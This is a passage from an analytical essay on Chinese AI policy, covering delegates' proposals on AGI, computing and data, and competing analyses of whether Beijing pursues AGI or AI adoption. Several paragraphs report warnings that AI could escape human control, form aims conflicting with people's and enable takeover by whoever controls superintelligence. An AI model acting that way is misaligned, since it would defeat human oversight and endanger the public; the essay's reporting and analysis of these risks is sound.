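Most of the other AI requests that year were about catching up with ChatGPT, and their proposers did not necessarily have AGI in mind. Zhou Hongyi, a CPPCC member who founded the internet security company 360, wanted China to create its own version of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. In an interview with China Securities Journal before the sessions, he said that OpenAI had concentrated on research, models and algorithms, while Microsoft supplied engineering and product expertise. He proposed pairing large technology companies with leading research institutions,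 and 360 could reasonably hope to fill Microsoft's role in one of those pairs. He also asked the state to support several national open-source projects for large models.

Liu Qingfeng is an NPC deputy and the chairman of iFlytek, a partly state-owned company known for voice recognition. ChinaTalk reports that he wanted a national platform to let research institutes and start-ups use public computing power to train models, and another to gather data and let them share it. He also asked for more support for Chinese chips, operating systems and other software, so that companies could build and run large models entirely on domestic technology. The United States put iFlytek on its export blacklist in 2019, so the company had more reason than most to want Chinese alternatives.

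Kou Gang, a CPPCC member and professor at a finance and economics university in Chengdu, gave the most detailed account of the computing problem. China had plenty of computing centres, but they worked separately, with different rules and user software. Some stood idle while others were overloaded. Kou proposed connecting them through dedicated lines into one network that could send work wherever there was capacity, with a single login and pay-as-you-go prices for smaller users. He also wanted emergency national research projects on large models and special funds for high-quality datasets. Kou had no AI company to promote, although researchers like him would presumably have received some of the funds.

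### Liu's national plan, 2024

By March 2024 the discussion had shifted, and most delegates talked about using AI in industry. Li Qiang had just announced AI+ in the Government Work Report. Qian Feng, a CPPCC member and engineer, called AI "merely a tool and means" for solving manufacturers' problems. Yu found that only a handful of delegates mentioned AGI research and that most regarded AGI as remote from China's economic needs.

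Liu was the main exception. He asked for a new national development plan that would build on the 2017 AI plan, correct China's weaknesses and promote AGI (Ma, 2024, *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country*). The plan was to cover computing power, data sharing, standards for evaluating AI, long-range research, specialist training, law and ethics. This is the clearest known request for a national AGI plan, which China still lacks.

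Liu supported it with an estimate, quoted by Yu, that iFlytek's model could match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, within six months. He added that the release of GPT-5 might widen the gap to more than a year, but that China could close it in one or two years if it organised its computing power, data and training resources well. The forecast presented iFlytek as close to the frontier but in need of help, which suited its request for state support.

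Liu may not have been asking for AGI in the usual English sense. Ma, who reported the request for China Daily, explains AGI as versatility in tasks such as writing essays, checking programs for bugs and making business plans, all of which ChatGPT could already do in 2024. Liu himself called large language models the "main battlefield", so his plan may have been mostly for better language models.

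Zhu's definition of general AI was far more demanding. He told reporters at the same sessions that it should be able to perform an unlimited number of tasks in everyday physical and social settings, find tasks for itself and act from its own values, according to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024). He still called general AI a strategic high ground, but in that interview he emphasised training talented people. The newspaper did not report another call for a "Two Bombs, One Satellite" effort.

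Another delegate did use the comparison that year, but for a narrower purpose. Zhang Yunquan, a CPPCC member who researches computing at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought that competition among hundreds of Chinese models had scattered the country's computing resources. Yu quotes Zhang as saying that the state should form teams for supercomputing and AI chips, modelled on the old programme. The aim was to build "sovereign" foundation models with China's own infrastructure, data and workforce. Zhang worried that sanctions would hurt China if it fell behind, and a government could accept that argument without taking a view on AGI.

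Other delegates' requests also fairly closely matched their companies' interests. Cao Peng of the online retailer JD.com urged wider use of Chinese processors and offered JD.com's experience as an example to follow. Zhou Yuan, who founded the question-and-answer site Zhihu, complained about a shortage of good Chinese text for training and wanted a system for trading data. These interests are a reason to be careful about treating delegates as independent experts on what China needs, though their advice may still have been sound, since people often know most about the problems of their own business.

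### Agents and loss of control, 2025 and 2026

The known proposals from 2025 continue the shift towards applications. The technology news site Laoyaoba describes delegates' suggestions on large models for industry and on a security system covering every stage of a model's use. Delegates may also have filed unreported proposals on AGI that year, since newspapers cover only a small share of submissions.

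In 2026 many delegates talked about agents. Gao Wen, an NPC deputy who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, described a rush to try an open-source agent that has a lobster icon and takes over a user's computer to carry out tasks. He told his delegation that people were afraid of missing out on "raising the lobster", according to Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026). Gao wanted large computing centres under national guidance to train models on cheap electricity, and smaller centres near users who need quick responses. He also thought China should keep using mature foreign technology alongside its own, a milder position on self-reliance than Liu's in 2023.

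Zhou Hongyi also turned to agents. His 2026 framework for the industry has "six forces": electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity. It prioritizes computing power for running models, platforms for agents, and AI-based security, according to China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026). At the same sessions he warned of "hacker agents", AI systems that carry out cyberattacks. He had raised a larger danger in 2024, when he listed the controllability of very powerful AI among the risks of general AI. That year he also called the development of large models a contest of national destiny. He then recommended that the government and state-owned companies work with firms that have "AI + security" capabilities. Yu called this "perhaps self-serving", since Zhou's company, 360, is such a firm.

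Qi Xiangdong, a CPPCC member who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin and is a vice chairman of the national federation that represents private business, gave the starkest warning of 2026. AI Safety in China reports that he cautioned that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier as it gains "superhuman" abilities and more permissions on computer systems. His concern had grown since 2023, when he mainly feared that ChatGPT would let people who cannot program become hackers.

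Qi and Zhou proposed responding by using AI in cyber defence, which both their companies sell. In 2024 Qi had asked for special funds and subsidised loans for AI security products, modelled on China's support for electric cars. Better defences would help against criminals with AI tools, but they would be a less complete answer to an AI system that had escaped control, because preventing that also depends on how developers train and test the system before anyone installs it.

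Zong Qiang, an NPC deputy from the state-owned operator China Telecom, joined them in recommending AI for defence and also proposed dedicated legislation. He claimed that AI-written malicious code and real-time fake voices were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100%. That number is hard to believe for fraud in general, though it may describe a narrower kind of attack.

Miao Wei, a former industry minister on the CPPCC's Standing Committee who had no security company to promote, also wrote a long article for People's Daily. He asked for stronger legal and ethical rules, "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI products under supervision, and an emergency system across several ministries with regular drills. None of these proposals depends on AGI, because an emergency team could be just as useful after an accident with a much more limited system.

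It is uncertain whether any delegate called for a national AGI programme in 2025 or 2026. Zhu hosted an episode of a People's Daily programme about AI+ in October 2026. In People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026), he describes AI as a strategic technology that is spreading through the economy and society at unprecedented speed. He may still want a moonshot, since he would be unlikely to call for a different policy on a Party newspaper's programme about official policy. His appearance shows that asking for a moonshot in 2023 had not made him unwelcome in official media.

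### What delegates asked for and what followed

The table compares the main requests related to AGI and large models with the central documents and measures that came later.

| Request | What later appeared | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (Zhu, 2023) | A Politburo sentence in April 2023 and half a sentence in the 2026 Five-Year Plan | A national AGI programme with a body in charge, dates or money |
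| A Chinese counterpart to Microsoft and OpenAI (Zhou, 2023) | General calls for closer ties between research and industry | An official national pairing |
| National open-source projects (Zhou, 2023) | Support for open-source communities in AI+ and the 2026 Government Work Report | A list of national large-model projects |
| A public computing platform (Liu, 2023) and a national computing network (Kou, 2023) | National coordination of computing power, links between centres and very large clusters | A single public platform for training large models |
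| A national data platform (Liu, 2023) | Measures to supply more and better data | One platform for all the basic data that large models need |
| A new national plan covering AGI (Liu, 2024) | The State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025 | AGI as a subject or goal |

Delegates' proposals match government policy most closely on computing. The 2026 Government Work Report called for better national coordination of computing power and for very large clusters, according to Xinhua's *China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026). In April the industry ministry announced that more than 70 high-capacity links had been built around the main computing hubs in about two years, China Electronics News reported. The ministry said it would keep joining computing centres into a network. This is close to what Kou described, though physical links alone do not give small companies the single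 login and common scheduling he also wanted.

Zhou got the open-source result he wanted, but without the set of national projects he had in mind. Companies such as DeepSeek released their models themselves. When Li Qiang's 2026 report described Chinese large models as leading the world's open-source ecosystem, the government was largely endorsing a success that already existed.

The State Council's opinions on AI+ cover most of the topics in Liu's proposed national plan, including computing power, data, skilled people and law. Liu wanted the plan to help China catch up with American models and build AGI, whereas AI+ is about putting AI to use.

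The nearest thing to a practical response on AGI was the industry ministry's 2023 innovation competition. China Electronics News counted 52 tasks across the competition's four fields. Those for general AI included useful but quite ordinary products, far less ambitious than building an atomic bomb. One was a cybersecurity model that by 2025 should work with more than three existing security systems and handle at least 30 kinds of task.

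### Why a match does not prove influence

Several of the matching policies were under way before the delegates made their requests. In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a scheme to build computing centres in energy-rich regions and connect them to the big cities. Kou asked for a national computing network 13 months later. The Five-Year Plan of 2021 had already promised support for open-source communities when Zhou asked for open-source projects. The premier presented AI+ on 5 March 2024, the day before China Daily published Liu's call for a national plan.

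The Politburo's sentence on general AI followed Zhu's proposal by only eight weeks, so it looks like a better case of a delegate's influence. But Zhu and the Politburo could easily both have been reacting to ChatGPT, which had made general AI a subject for governments everywhere, and the leadership has its own advisers and ministries. The sentence also contains nothing specific to Zhu's proposal, such as his national clusters of laboratories and funds.

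The centre can also influence the delegates. Zhou's main request moved from matching OpenAI in 2023 to industrial applications in 2024 and agents in 2026, broadly in line with the Government Work Reports. Zhu went from proposing an AGI moonshot to presenting AI+ for People's Daily. Changes in the technology and the market probably explain some of this, particularly for a businessman like Zhou. But delegates also know what the premier has just announced, and a request that fits it is more likely to get a favourable reply.

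Selection is also a problem, because with more than ten thousand requests a year, some will resemble later policy by chance, and state media have a reason to write about those. *NPC deputy advocates for deeper AI-manufacturing integration*, by Yunpeng in People's Daily, describes one request that resembled later policy. Zhang Fan, an NPC deputy and vice president of the state-owned China Electrical Equipment Group, filed a suggestion in 2025 on combining AI with manufacturing. He asked for AI plans for particular industries, shared innovation centres, specialised models, better industrial data and more people trained in both fields. The industry ministry and other departments then consulted him through field visits and meetings. Eight departments later issued a plan for AI in manufacturing with measures on industry models, data and training.

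This is better evidence of influence than similar wording alone, because the ministry discussed the subject with Zhang after he raised it. The resulting document, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, is also unusually detailed about how industries should use large models. But Zhang was asking for more of what the government already wanted, and his five requests are general enough that many people in manufacturing would have made them. The consultations may have improved the policy's details without changing its direction. Showing influence would require a distinctive idea that appears first in a delegate's proposal and later in a ministry document, but the proposals are usually unavailable.

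Delegates' requests can still help predict policy, even where they do not cause it. In March 2024, Yu expected the government to support industrial applications, hardware, data, AI education and security if officials took that year's proposals seriously. The AI+ opinions of 2025 covered all of these. The policy that followed was closer to the views of the delegates who thought AGI was a distraction from the real economy than to Liu's.

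The absence of a national AGI programme is harder to interpret than the cases where policy matched delegates' requests. The state could have started one in secret, decided that private companies were doing well enough, or put the question off. But Zhu publicly asked for a "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme for AGI at the same sessions where delegates asked for computing, data and open source, and the centre acted on those other requests. Those measures help anyone who uses AI, including hospitals, factories and city governments. Zhu's programme would have required the leadership to commit scarce chips and people to AGI in particular, and it has published no such commitment since 2023.

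## The view that Beijing wants AI in use, not AGI

The simplest explanation for the missing AGI strategy is that China's leaders are not pursuing AGI. On this view, they care a great deal about AI but want it used in factories, hospitals and government offices, and do not share the American preoccupation with AGI.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, has made the fullest case for this view. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), he writes that Beijing and Washington largely agree about what is at stake in quantum technology, fusion and space. AI is arguably more important than any of those fields, yet only Washington talks about a race to AGI. In April he went further, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings, 2026).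 By June he was describing China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning convinced of the importance of AI but not of AGI (Hass, Chan and Edelman, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, 2026).

The consultancy Trivium China reached a similar view in August 2025, reasoning from China's economic problems. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in DigiChina's forum on Xi's 2025 study session that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption. She believes this explains why, after ChatGPT, the government worked on market reform and wider access to data and computing power instead of putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

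Chan gives three reasons, of unequal strength, for Beijing's lack of interest in AGI: it has doubts about the pace and route of progress, it does not believe that the first country to reach AGI takes everything, and it tends to see AI as one more general-purpose technology.

### Doubt about the pace and the route

Many American AI leaders believe in scaling laws, under which models improve regularly as developers add computing power and data, and they expect further scaling to lead to AGI. Chan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who said in February 2026 that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. Chan finds no forecasts this short from Chinese technology leaders. He says a senior DeepSeek researcher's warning that AI could take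 over human work in 10 to 20 years was rare. Chinese policy documents contain timetables for adopting AI but none for a sudden take-off in its capabilities.

Some Chinese researchers also have a different route to AGI in mind. Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Z.ai, describes building a "brain", giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn continuously from the results of acting in the world (translated by Chan in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). Yang Jianlei, writing in the Party periodical Red Flag Manuscripts, wants China to stop depending on the Western "brute-force aesthetics" (暴力美学) of piling up chips and electricity (Yang, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, 2026). If a government thinks AGI is distant and that nobody knows how to reach it, it could sensibly leave the problem to researchers for now.

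Chan published this in February 2026, and events since then have tested it more than his other two reasons. Chinese officials and official media do talk about the speed of progress, but this language is not new and does not show that anyone expects AGI soon. In January a People's Daily commentator opened a dialogue on superintelligence with the AI researcher Zeng Yi by remarking on the breakneck progress of 2025 and people's enthusiasm for discussing general AI (Peng and Zeng, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, 2026). In his July speech at the World AI Conference, Xi said the technological revolution was "advancing at a faster pace". Helen Toner had already noticed "rapid progress" in the summary of the April 2025 study session.

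Officials' conclusions about how to respond to AI's rapid progress have changed less. Two days after Xi's speech, a commentator on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, wrote that AI was advancing "a thousand li a day" and recommended domestic innovation, strong industries, more uses for AI, and better risk assessment (Qiushi, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, 2026). All four recommendations were already in the AI+ opinions a year earlier.

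An article published by Qiushi in mid-November fits Chan's account less well. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned of an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI systems might form aims that conflict with what people want and put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest statement about existential risk yet in a publication of such standing. However, some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and the article may express only the journal's own view. It also does not call for slowing down.

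Still, a Party journal would hardly warn about an intelligence explosion if everyone in the Party thought the idea was American science fiction. In one popular version of the view, Chinese leaders are not much troubled by rogue AI and worry mainly about AI that others turn against the regime. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios in September, takes this position and cites a warning from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, about "cognitive warfare against China". That worry is real, but the journal article suggests that it is not the only one.

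Chan's claim about pace is therefore more accurate about policy than about belief. No Chinese leader is known to have given a date for AGI, and the plans still set targets for adoption. But some people close to the leadership now take very fast progress seriously. This need not make Beijing want AGI, since leaders who believed the Qiushi warning would have a new reason not to want it. They would, however, be avoiding it out of fear rather than the indifference Chan described in February.

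### No prize for coming first

American discussions of AGI, especially military ones, often assume that the first country to reach it will gain a lead nobody else can overcome. Chan detects a more relaxed attitude in China, where people seem to think they could catch up quickly even if the United States got there first.

His evidence comes from a summit on AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026. Yao Shunyu, whom the internet company Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they had with electric cars. Yang Qiang, another speaker, compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States before China caught up and took the lead in consumer applications such as WeChat.

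The record since then gives them some support. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, an essay for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in a July ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhou concludes that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. VandeHei estimates that China is about half a year behind. If China can stay that close while spending far less, it has some reason to let American companies pay for the exploration.

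R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser who appeared with Chan on the June podcast, doubts that there is a finishing line. He said that no announcement will mark AGI's arrival, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. He thinks power comes from spreading AI through an economy, and that a model with perfect test scores does little for a country if it stays in a laboratory.

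The problem with the comparison to electric cars is that AI might speed up AI research, so a small lead could grow. An early lead in electric cars did not make the leader's engineers much faster at designing the next car.

Suppose, for example, that American and Chinese laboratories both advance by 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and that the Chinese are six months, or 5 points, behind. American AI then becomes good enough to double the speed of American research. Six months later, Chinese AI reaches the same level and doubles the speed of Chinese research too. In those six months the Americans have gained 10 points and the Chinese 5, so the gap has doubled to 10 points, although the Chinese are still only six months behind. If further progress brings further doublings of research speed, the gap will keep growing even though the delay stays the same.

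This example favors the follower because it assumes that China gets the same acceleration from its AI. Faster research may need a lot of computing power for experiments, and China has less. If so, the delay would also grow. But a follower can learn from published work. It can also train its models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, at least while the leader lets outsiders use its best models.

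Others may well be able to catch up, but that gives little comfort if the leader could do something irreversible during the six months, such as disabling a rival's computer networks or gaining a decisive military advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of very fast progress. Nobody knows whether a lead of a few months would be enough. But a government confident about catching up would need a view on this, and the analogies with cars and WeChat do not provide one.

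Chinese researchers are well aware of the mechanism. According to the LessWrong post, Z.ai (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist, a job Yao held when Chan wrote, calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". This suggests these researchers expect to benefit from the acceleration themselves, which would make the example above roughly right.

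A more basic problem is that Chan uses Yao and Yang to explain what Beijing thinks, but they do not make policy, and Chinese opinion is divided. When Zhu Songchun asked for a national AGI programme in 2023, he assumed that the first country to succeed would gain a major advantage. Yang Jianlei worries more about China's long habit of "follower-style innovation" (跟随式创新) than about its shortage of chips, whereas Yao presents much the same habit as a strength. Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum on the study session, thought that the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and that it increasingly believed the United States wanted AGI to gain a decisive advantage over China. If he is right, Chinese leaders could worry that the United States believes in a winner-take-all race even if they do not.

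This is the weakest of Chan's three reasons, because he has shown that some prominent Chinese scientists are confident about catching up, but not that the Politburo is.

### AI as the next electricity

Chan has a stronger case when he says that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves many other activities, as electricity and computers do. He compares AI+ with Internet+, a 2015 initiative to spread the internet through industry and public services. As Chan puts it, nobody "won" the internet, and what mattered was who would make the most of it over the long run. Both initiatives belong to a series of campaigns that Chinese officials call informatisation, digitisation and "intelligentisation" (智能化).

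Xi's July speech, five months after Chan's article, fits this view closely. Xi said the steam engine, electricity and the internet had each brought a giant leap in development. He placed AI after them and called it a "new engine" of world growth. He wanted it to help upgrade old industries as well as create new ones.

Yang Jianlei describes AI in Marxist terms as a new tool of production, whose purpose is to free people from dull, heavy or dangerous work. He writes that it is neither mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and that people do not want to develop a "mind" independent of them. Yang warns that misunderstanding this could lead to "strategic misjudgement" (战略误判). He also thinks that global competition is shifting from model size to practical use, where China is strongest. Zhou Li similarly describes AI as first of all a tool made by humans. Neither man speaks for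 the government, but their essays show that some Chinese writers do hold the philosophy of AI that Chan uses to explain a gap in the documents.

Comparing AI with earlier technologies is still a large claim, however. Britain industrialised first and used its advantage to defeat China in the Opium Wars, a history that Chinese officials learn at school. Anyone who ranks AI with the steam engine therefore has good reason to fear coming second. Xi's question about getting along with thinking machines also did not arise with electricity.

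Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, says the plan is full of competitive language, including a call to "win the strategic initiative" and military metaphors about storming fortified positions. The belief that AI is a general-purpose technology explains why Beijing wants it used everywhere, but does not show that Beijing is unconcerned about who has the best version.

### The economic case

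Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* (2025) explains that the leadership wants AI to sustain economic growth as the population shrinks and ages. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021 and is forecast to fall by 100 to 200 million by 2050. The share of people over 60 is expected to rise from around 22% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2035. The fertility rate was 1.0 children per woman in 2024, below the 2.1 needed to keep the population stable. Yet the leadership wants economic growth to average at least 4.5% a year through 2035, and it can no longer rely on cheap labour, rapid urbanisation and a housing boom to achieve this.

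That leaves total factor productivity, the part of output that cannot be attributed to more workers or equipment. If a factory has the same workers, hours and machines as last year but makes 1,030 units instead of 1,000, its total factor productivity has risen by 3%.

The same reasoning works for a country. In an invented example, labour and capital each account for half of an economy's production, and capital grows by 4% a year. If the workforce grows by 1%, the two together add 2.5% to output, and total factor productivity has to rise by 2% for the economy to grow by 4.5%. If the workforce shrinks by 1%, they add only 1.5%, and productivity has to rise by 3% to reach the same growth. This is why an ageing country might become so interested in efficiency.

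In an explanation of AI+ that Trivium quotes, China's planning ministry, the NDRC, wrote that the initiative "can reshape the path to improving total factor productivity". Trivium concludes that China's real AI race is against its own demographic and economic clock. Easing those pressures depends on millions of ordinary firms using AI soon, and an advanced model that arrived in 2035 would be too late to help with much of that.

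VandeHei reports that the population has fallen for four years in a row, but also that youth unemployment is 19%, about twice the American rate, so China is not short of workers at the moment. It also has strong supply and weak demand, and AI that helps factories make more goods will not by itself increase demand for them. Trivium responds that AI+ is partly meant to stimulate spending on services and new devices, and that the shortage of workers will get worse over the next decade. That is reasonable, but it means the policy could increase unemployment before it solves the labour shortage.

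The more serious problem is that the economic case does not, on its own, count against AGI. A machine that could do any cognitive task would raise productivity enormously, which would be especially useful to a country that is running out of workers. If Chinese leaders thought AGI was five years away, Trivium's figures would support a crash programme to build it. The figures favour AI+ only if AGI is distant or uncertain, so Trivium's case depends on Chan's point about pace, the one that has come into doubt in 2026.

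### Ding's doubt about diffusion

Even if Beijing has chosen adoption, China may not be good at it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at pioneering new technologies than at spreading them through its economy. In remarks quoted by Trivium, he gives two causes. The first is that a general-purpose technology has to reach small and medium-sized businesses in countless industries, and market forces spread it to them faster than central planners do. The second is that China trains excellent AI researchers at its top universities but lacks strong institutions for training ordinary engineers.

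Trivium partly agrees, and adds figures on state-owned enterprises, which the government wants to lead AI adoption in heavy industry. In a 2022 survey, only 4.5% of their executives said digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60% said their firms were still at an early stage. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium, cites low cloud use as another sign of the problem. About 28% of Chinese organisations' computing use is in the cloud, by one state think tank's measure, against roughly 60% in the United States, because state firms and agencies have preferred to run their own equipment. Ben Murphy of CSET adds in the same forum that an unusually large share of Chinese research breakthroughs happen in state universities and institutes, away from the companies that could sell them.

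Some evidence goes against Ding's view. Trivium points out that Chinese consumers adopted digital payments and online platforms very quickly, and according to VandeHei, more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 were in China. China seems good at spreading technology to consumers and large modern factories, but worse at reaching older state firms and small businesses.

Beijing could still want diffusion even if Ding is right that China is bad at it. A government that knew about this weakness would have good reason to issue a long document telling all its ministries and provinces to work on it. Murphy reads the Five-Year Plan's greater emphasis on companies as a tacit admission that the gap between research and use has widened.

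Ding's argument undermines the idea that China can safely reach AGI second. If the United States got there first and China copied it six months later, China would still have to get it into use, and on Ding's account American firms would do that faster as well. His argument also makes Beijing's preference for AI in use over AGI look less permanent. If AI+ misses its 2027 and 2030 targets, officials might decide that they need more capable systems, which could perhaps do some of the work of the engineers that small firms cannot find.

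### Whether Beijing could want both

Wanting AI in use does not rule out wanting AGI. Some of the research that AI+ supports would help with both. If Zhang Peng is right that a machine has to learn by acting in the world, China's robots and factories could even help lead to AGI. The two aims do compete for the best chips and researchers, but a large country can fund both, and a government can put one first without rejecting the other.

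Chan's later work gives another reason to doubt that the leadership is uninterested in AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), he writes that China's approach is "partly driven by necessity", since its companies have fewer advanced chips and less money. He told the House committee that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and a race to AGI. China may be emphasising adoption because it can win that contest. If so, its priorities could change once it has enough chips. Chan cites Beijing's conduct on chips, computing power and open models as evidence that it is not racing to AGI, but the chip shortage makes that conduct hard to interpret.

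The other analysts who hold this view make more limited claims. Trivium says explicitly that it does not deny state support for AGI research or for companies that pursue AGI. Johanna Costigan, in the forum on the 2025 study session, thought that policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was useful to the economy and reasonably safe. The documents fit this milder position better than they fit Chan's statement to Congress. They show that the leadership has organised its AI policy around adoption, but not that it would rather do without AGI.

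Trivium thinks Beijing might still issue an AGI policy one day, because Chinese technology officials tend to follow global fashions. When Mark Zuckerberg called the metaverse the next frontier, Chinese national and local governments adopted the word within a year, but their policies were mostly about industrial uses of virtual reality. An AGI plan could likewise consist largely of AI+ under a new name.

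## The view that the state is already pursuing AGI

Chan treats AI+ as a sign that Beijing would rather put AI to use than race to AGI. Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, sees the same policy as part of an AGI strategy. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), published five weeks after the State Council issued the AI+ opinions, he calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party's technology planners. He argues that the strategy exists, but that observers have to piece it together from speeches, ministry meetings, city programmes and laboratories.

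William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and his colleagues at CSET reach a similar conclusion, mostly from evidence about research. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes AGI as a goal shared by Chinese companies, institutes and the national government.

### Johnson's argument

Johnson does not number his premises, but there are four:

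1. Frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy support each other.
2. General AI is part of what the Party means by the "frontier".
3. Local governments turn the centre's aims into programmes, and several now have programmes for general AI.
4. AI+ has built all this into national goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

If all four are true, China has an AGI strategy even though no central document is devoted to one.

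Johnson gives a political reason for linking research and diffusion. Putting AI to use brings the Party growth and legitimacy, and breakthroughs bring technology that foreign governments cannot withhold. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) adds a technical reason. Many prominent Chinese scientists agree with Zhang Peng of Z.ai that a machine has to learn by acting in the world. On that view, a country that filled its economy with robots would also be doing AGI research. Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua University, expects embodied intelligence to bring AI to the level of AGI.

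This is the soundest part of the argument, and it weakens Chan's, but it doesn't show that the government wants AGI.

The claim about the "frontier" needs more support than Johnson gives it. He relies on the 2017 AI plan, which lists general AI as a research topic, and on Xi's speeches to the Politburo. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" (无人区) of AI and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. Johnson concludes that this "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". But in 2018 the uncharted zones of AI included reliable self-driving cars and programs that could hold a decent conversation, and a scientist could have answered Xi's call by working on either.

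The other two premises depend on what local governments and the State Council actually did.

### Institutes in Beijing and Wuhan

The best evidence that the state pays for AGI research is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). It opened in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, with support from the city's Party committee and government. Johnson lists the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education as joint backers, and Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Zhu Songchun founded the institute after returning from the University of California, Los Angeles, and later asked the CPPCC for a national AGI programme. BIGAI's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which is close to AGI in the usual English sense.

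BIGAI's slogan is "small data, big tasks" (小数据，大任务). Developers of large language models do roughly the opposite, training them on enormous amounts of data to predict the next word. Zhu's team wants a system to learn by acting in a real environment or a close simulation of one. The team also gives the system values that motivate it to explore but also limit what it learns and does. Hannas and colleagues believe these values are partly meant to protect the Party's priorities.

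Zhu is also chief scientist of an institute that Peking University set up in Wuhan in November 2022. Its researchers are building a "large-scale social simulator". Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, described it in March 2025 as a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out decisions and see their long-term effects. Hannas and colleagues think the AI is meant to learn from the people whose behaviour it helps to manage, and eventually to develop into AGI. They expect a national rollout if the project succeeds, because Chinese technology initiatives often begin with a local demonstration.

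Zhu himself has emphasised more ordinary uses, such as early warnings and monitoring the flow of people through very large cities. A city government would have good reason to buy such a tool even if it never became more intelligent. Wuhan's support is therefore weak evidence that officials want AGI, although the scientists they fund clearly do.

A second group of researchers works in the same Wuhan development zone. In May 2021 the zone, Huawei and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". The institute's main product there is Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data. According to Hannas and colleagues, the two largest state-funded AGI research groups in China are the Institute of Automation with its affiliated university, and BIGAI with Peking and Tsinghua universities.

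There are several smaller AGI institutions. Chan mentions an institute for general AI in Chongqing and a new AGI centre at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. Johnson points to the AGI High-Performance Software Innovation Center, which the Academy's Institute of Software opened in 2024. This centre matters more than another city laboratory would, because the Academy is a central body. But it studies new kinds of parallel software, uses in scientific computing and how large models work, which an institute of software might well study without calling the work AGI.

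Chan objects that Beijing is not behaving like a government in a race, since it has not, for example, centralised the country's computing power. The institutes' work partly answers this objection, because someone looking for ever larger models in ever larger data centres, as in the United States, could overlook a state that was pursuing AGI through robots, simulations and brain science. Even so, the Chinese models that compete with American ones have come from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. If the leadership had made AGI a top priority, it would be odd to leave the most successful work to private firms and give the state institutes the approaches less likely to succeed.

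### Programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai

Beijing's city government issued its measures on general AI in May 2023, a few weeks after the Politburo mentioned the subject. Heide finds that the city worried most about computing power and called the need "urgent" in one document. It planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre, give local teams priority, and draw on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei for more. It also recruited nine founding members for a data partnership and proposed a platform for crowdsourced data labelling.

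Some of the measures go beyond what a city would need to help its chatbot companies. One section is about "exploring new paths" to general AI through agents, embodied systems and brain-inspired systems. Officials also wanted independent non-profit bodies to evaluate models, and more research on "intent alignment", or getting a model to do what people intend. Johnson calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan thinks they hardly differ from ordinary AI policy, apart from the name. Chan is right about most of the text, which deals with computing power, data and applications, but the section on new paths gives some support to Johnson's view.

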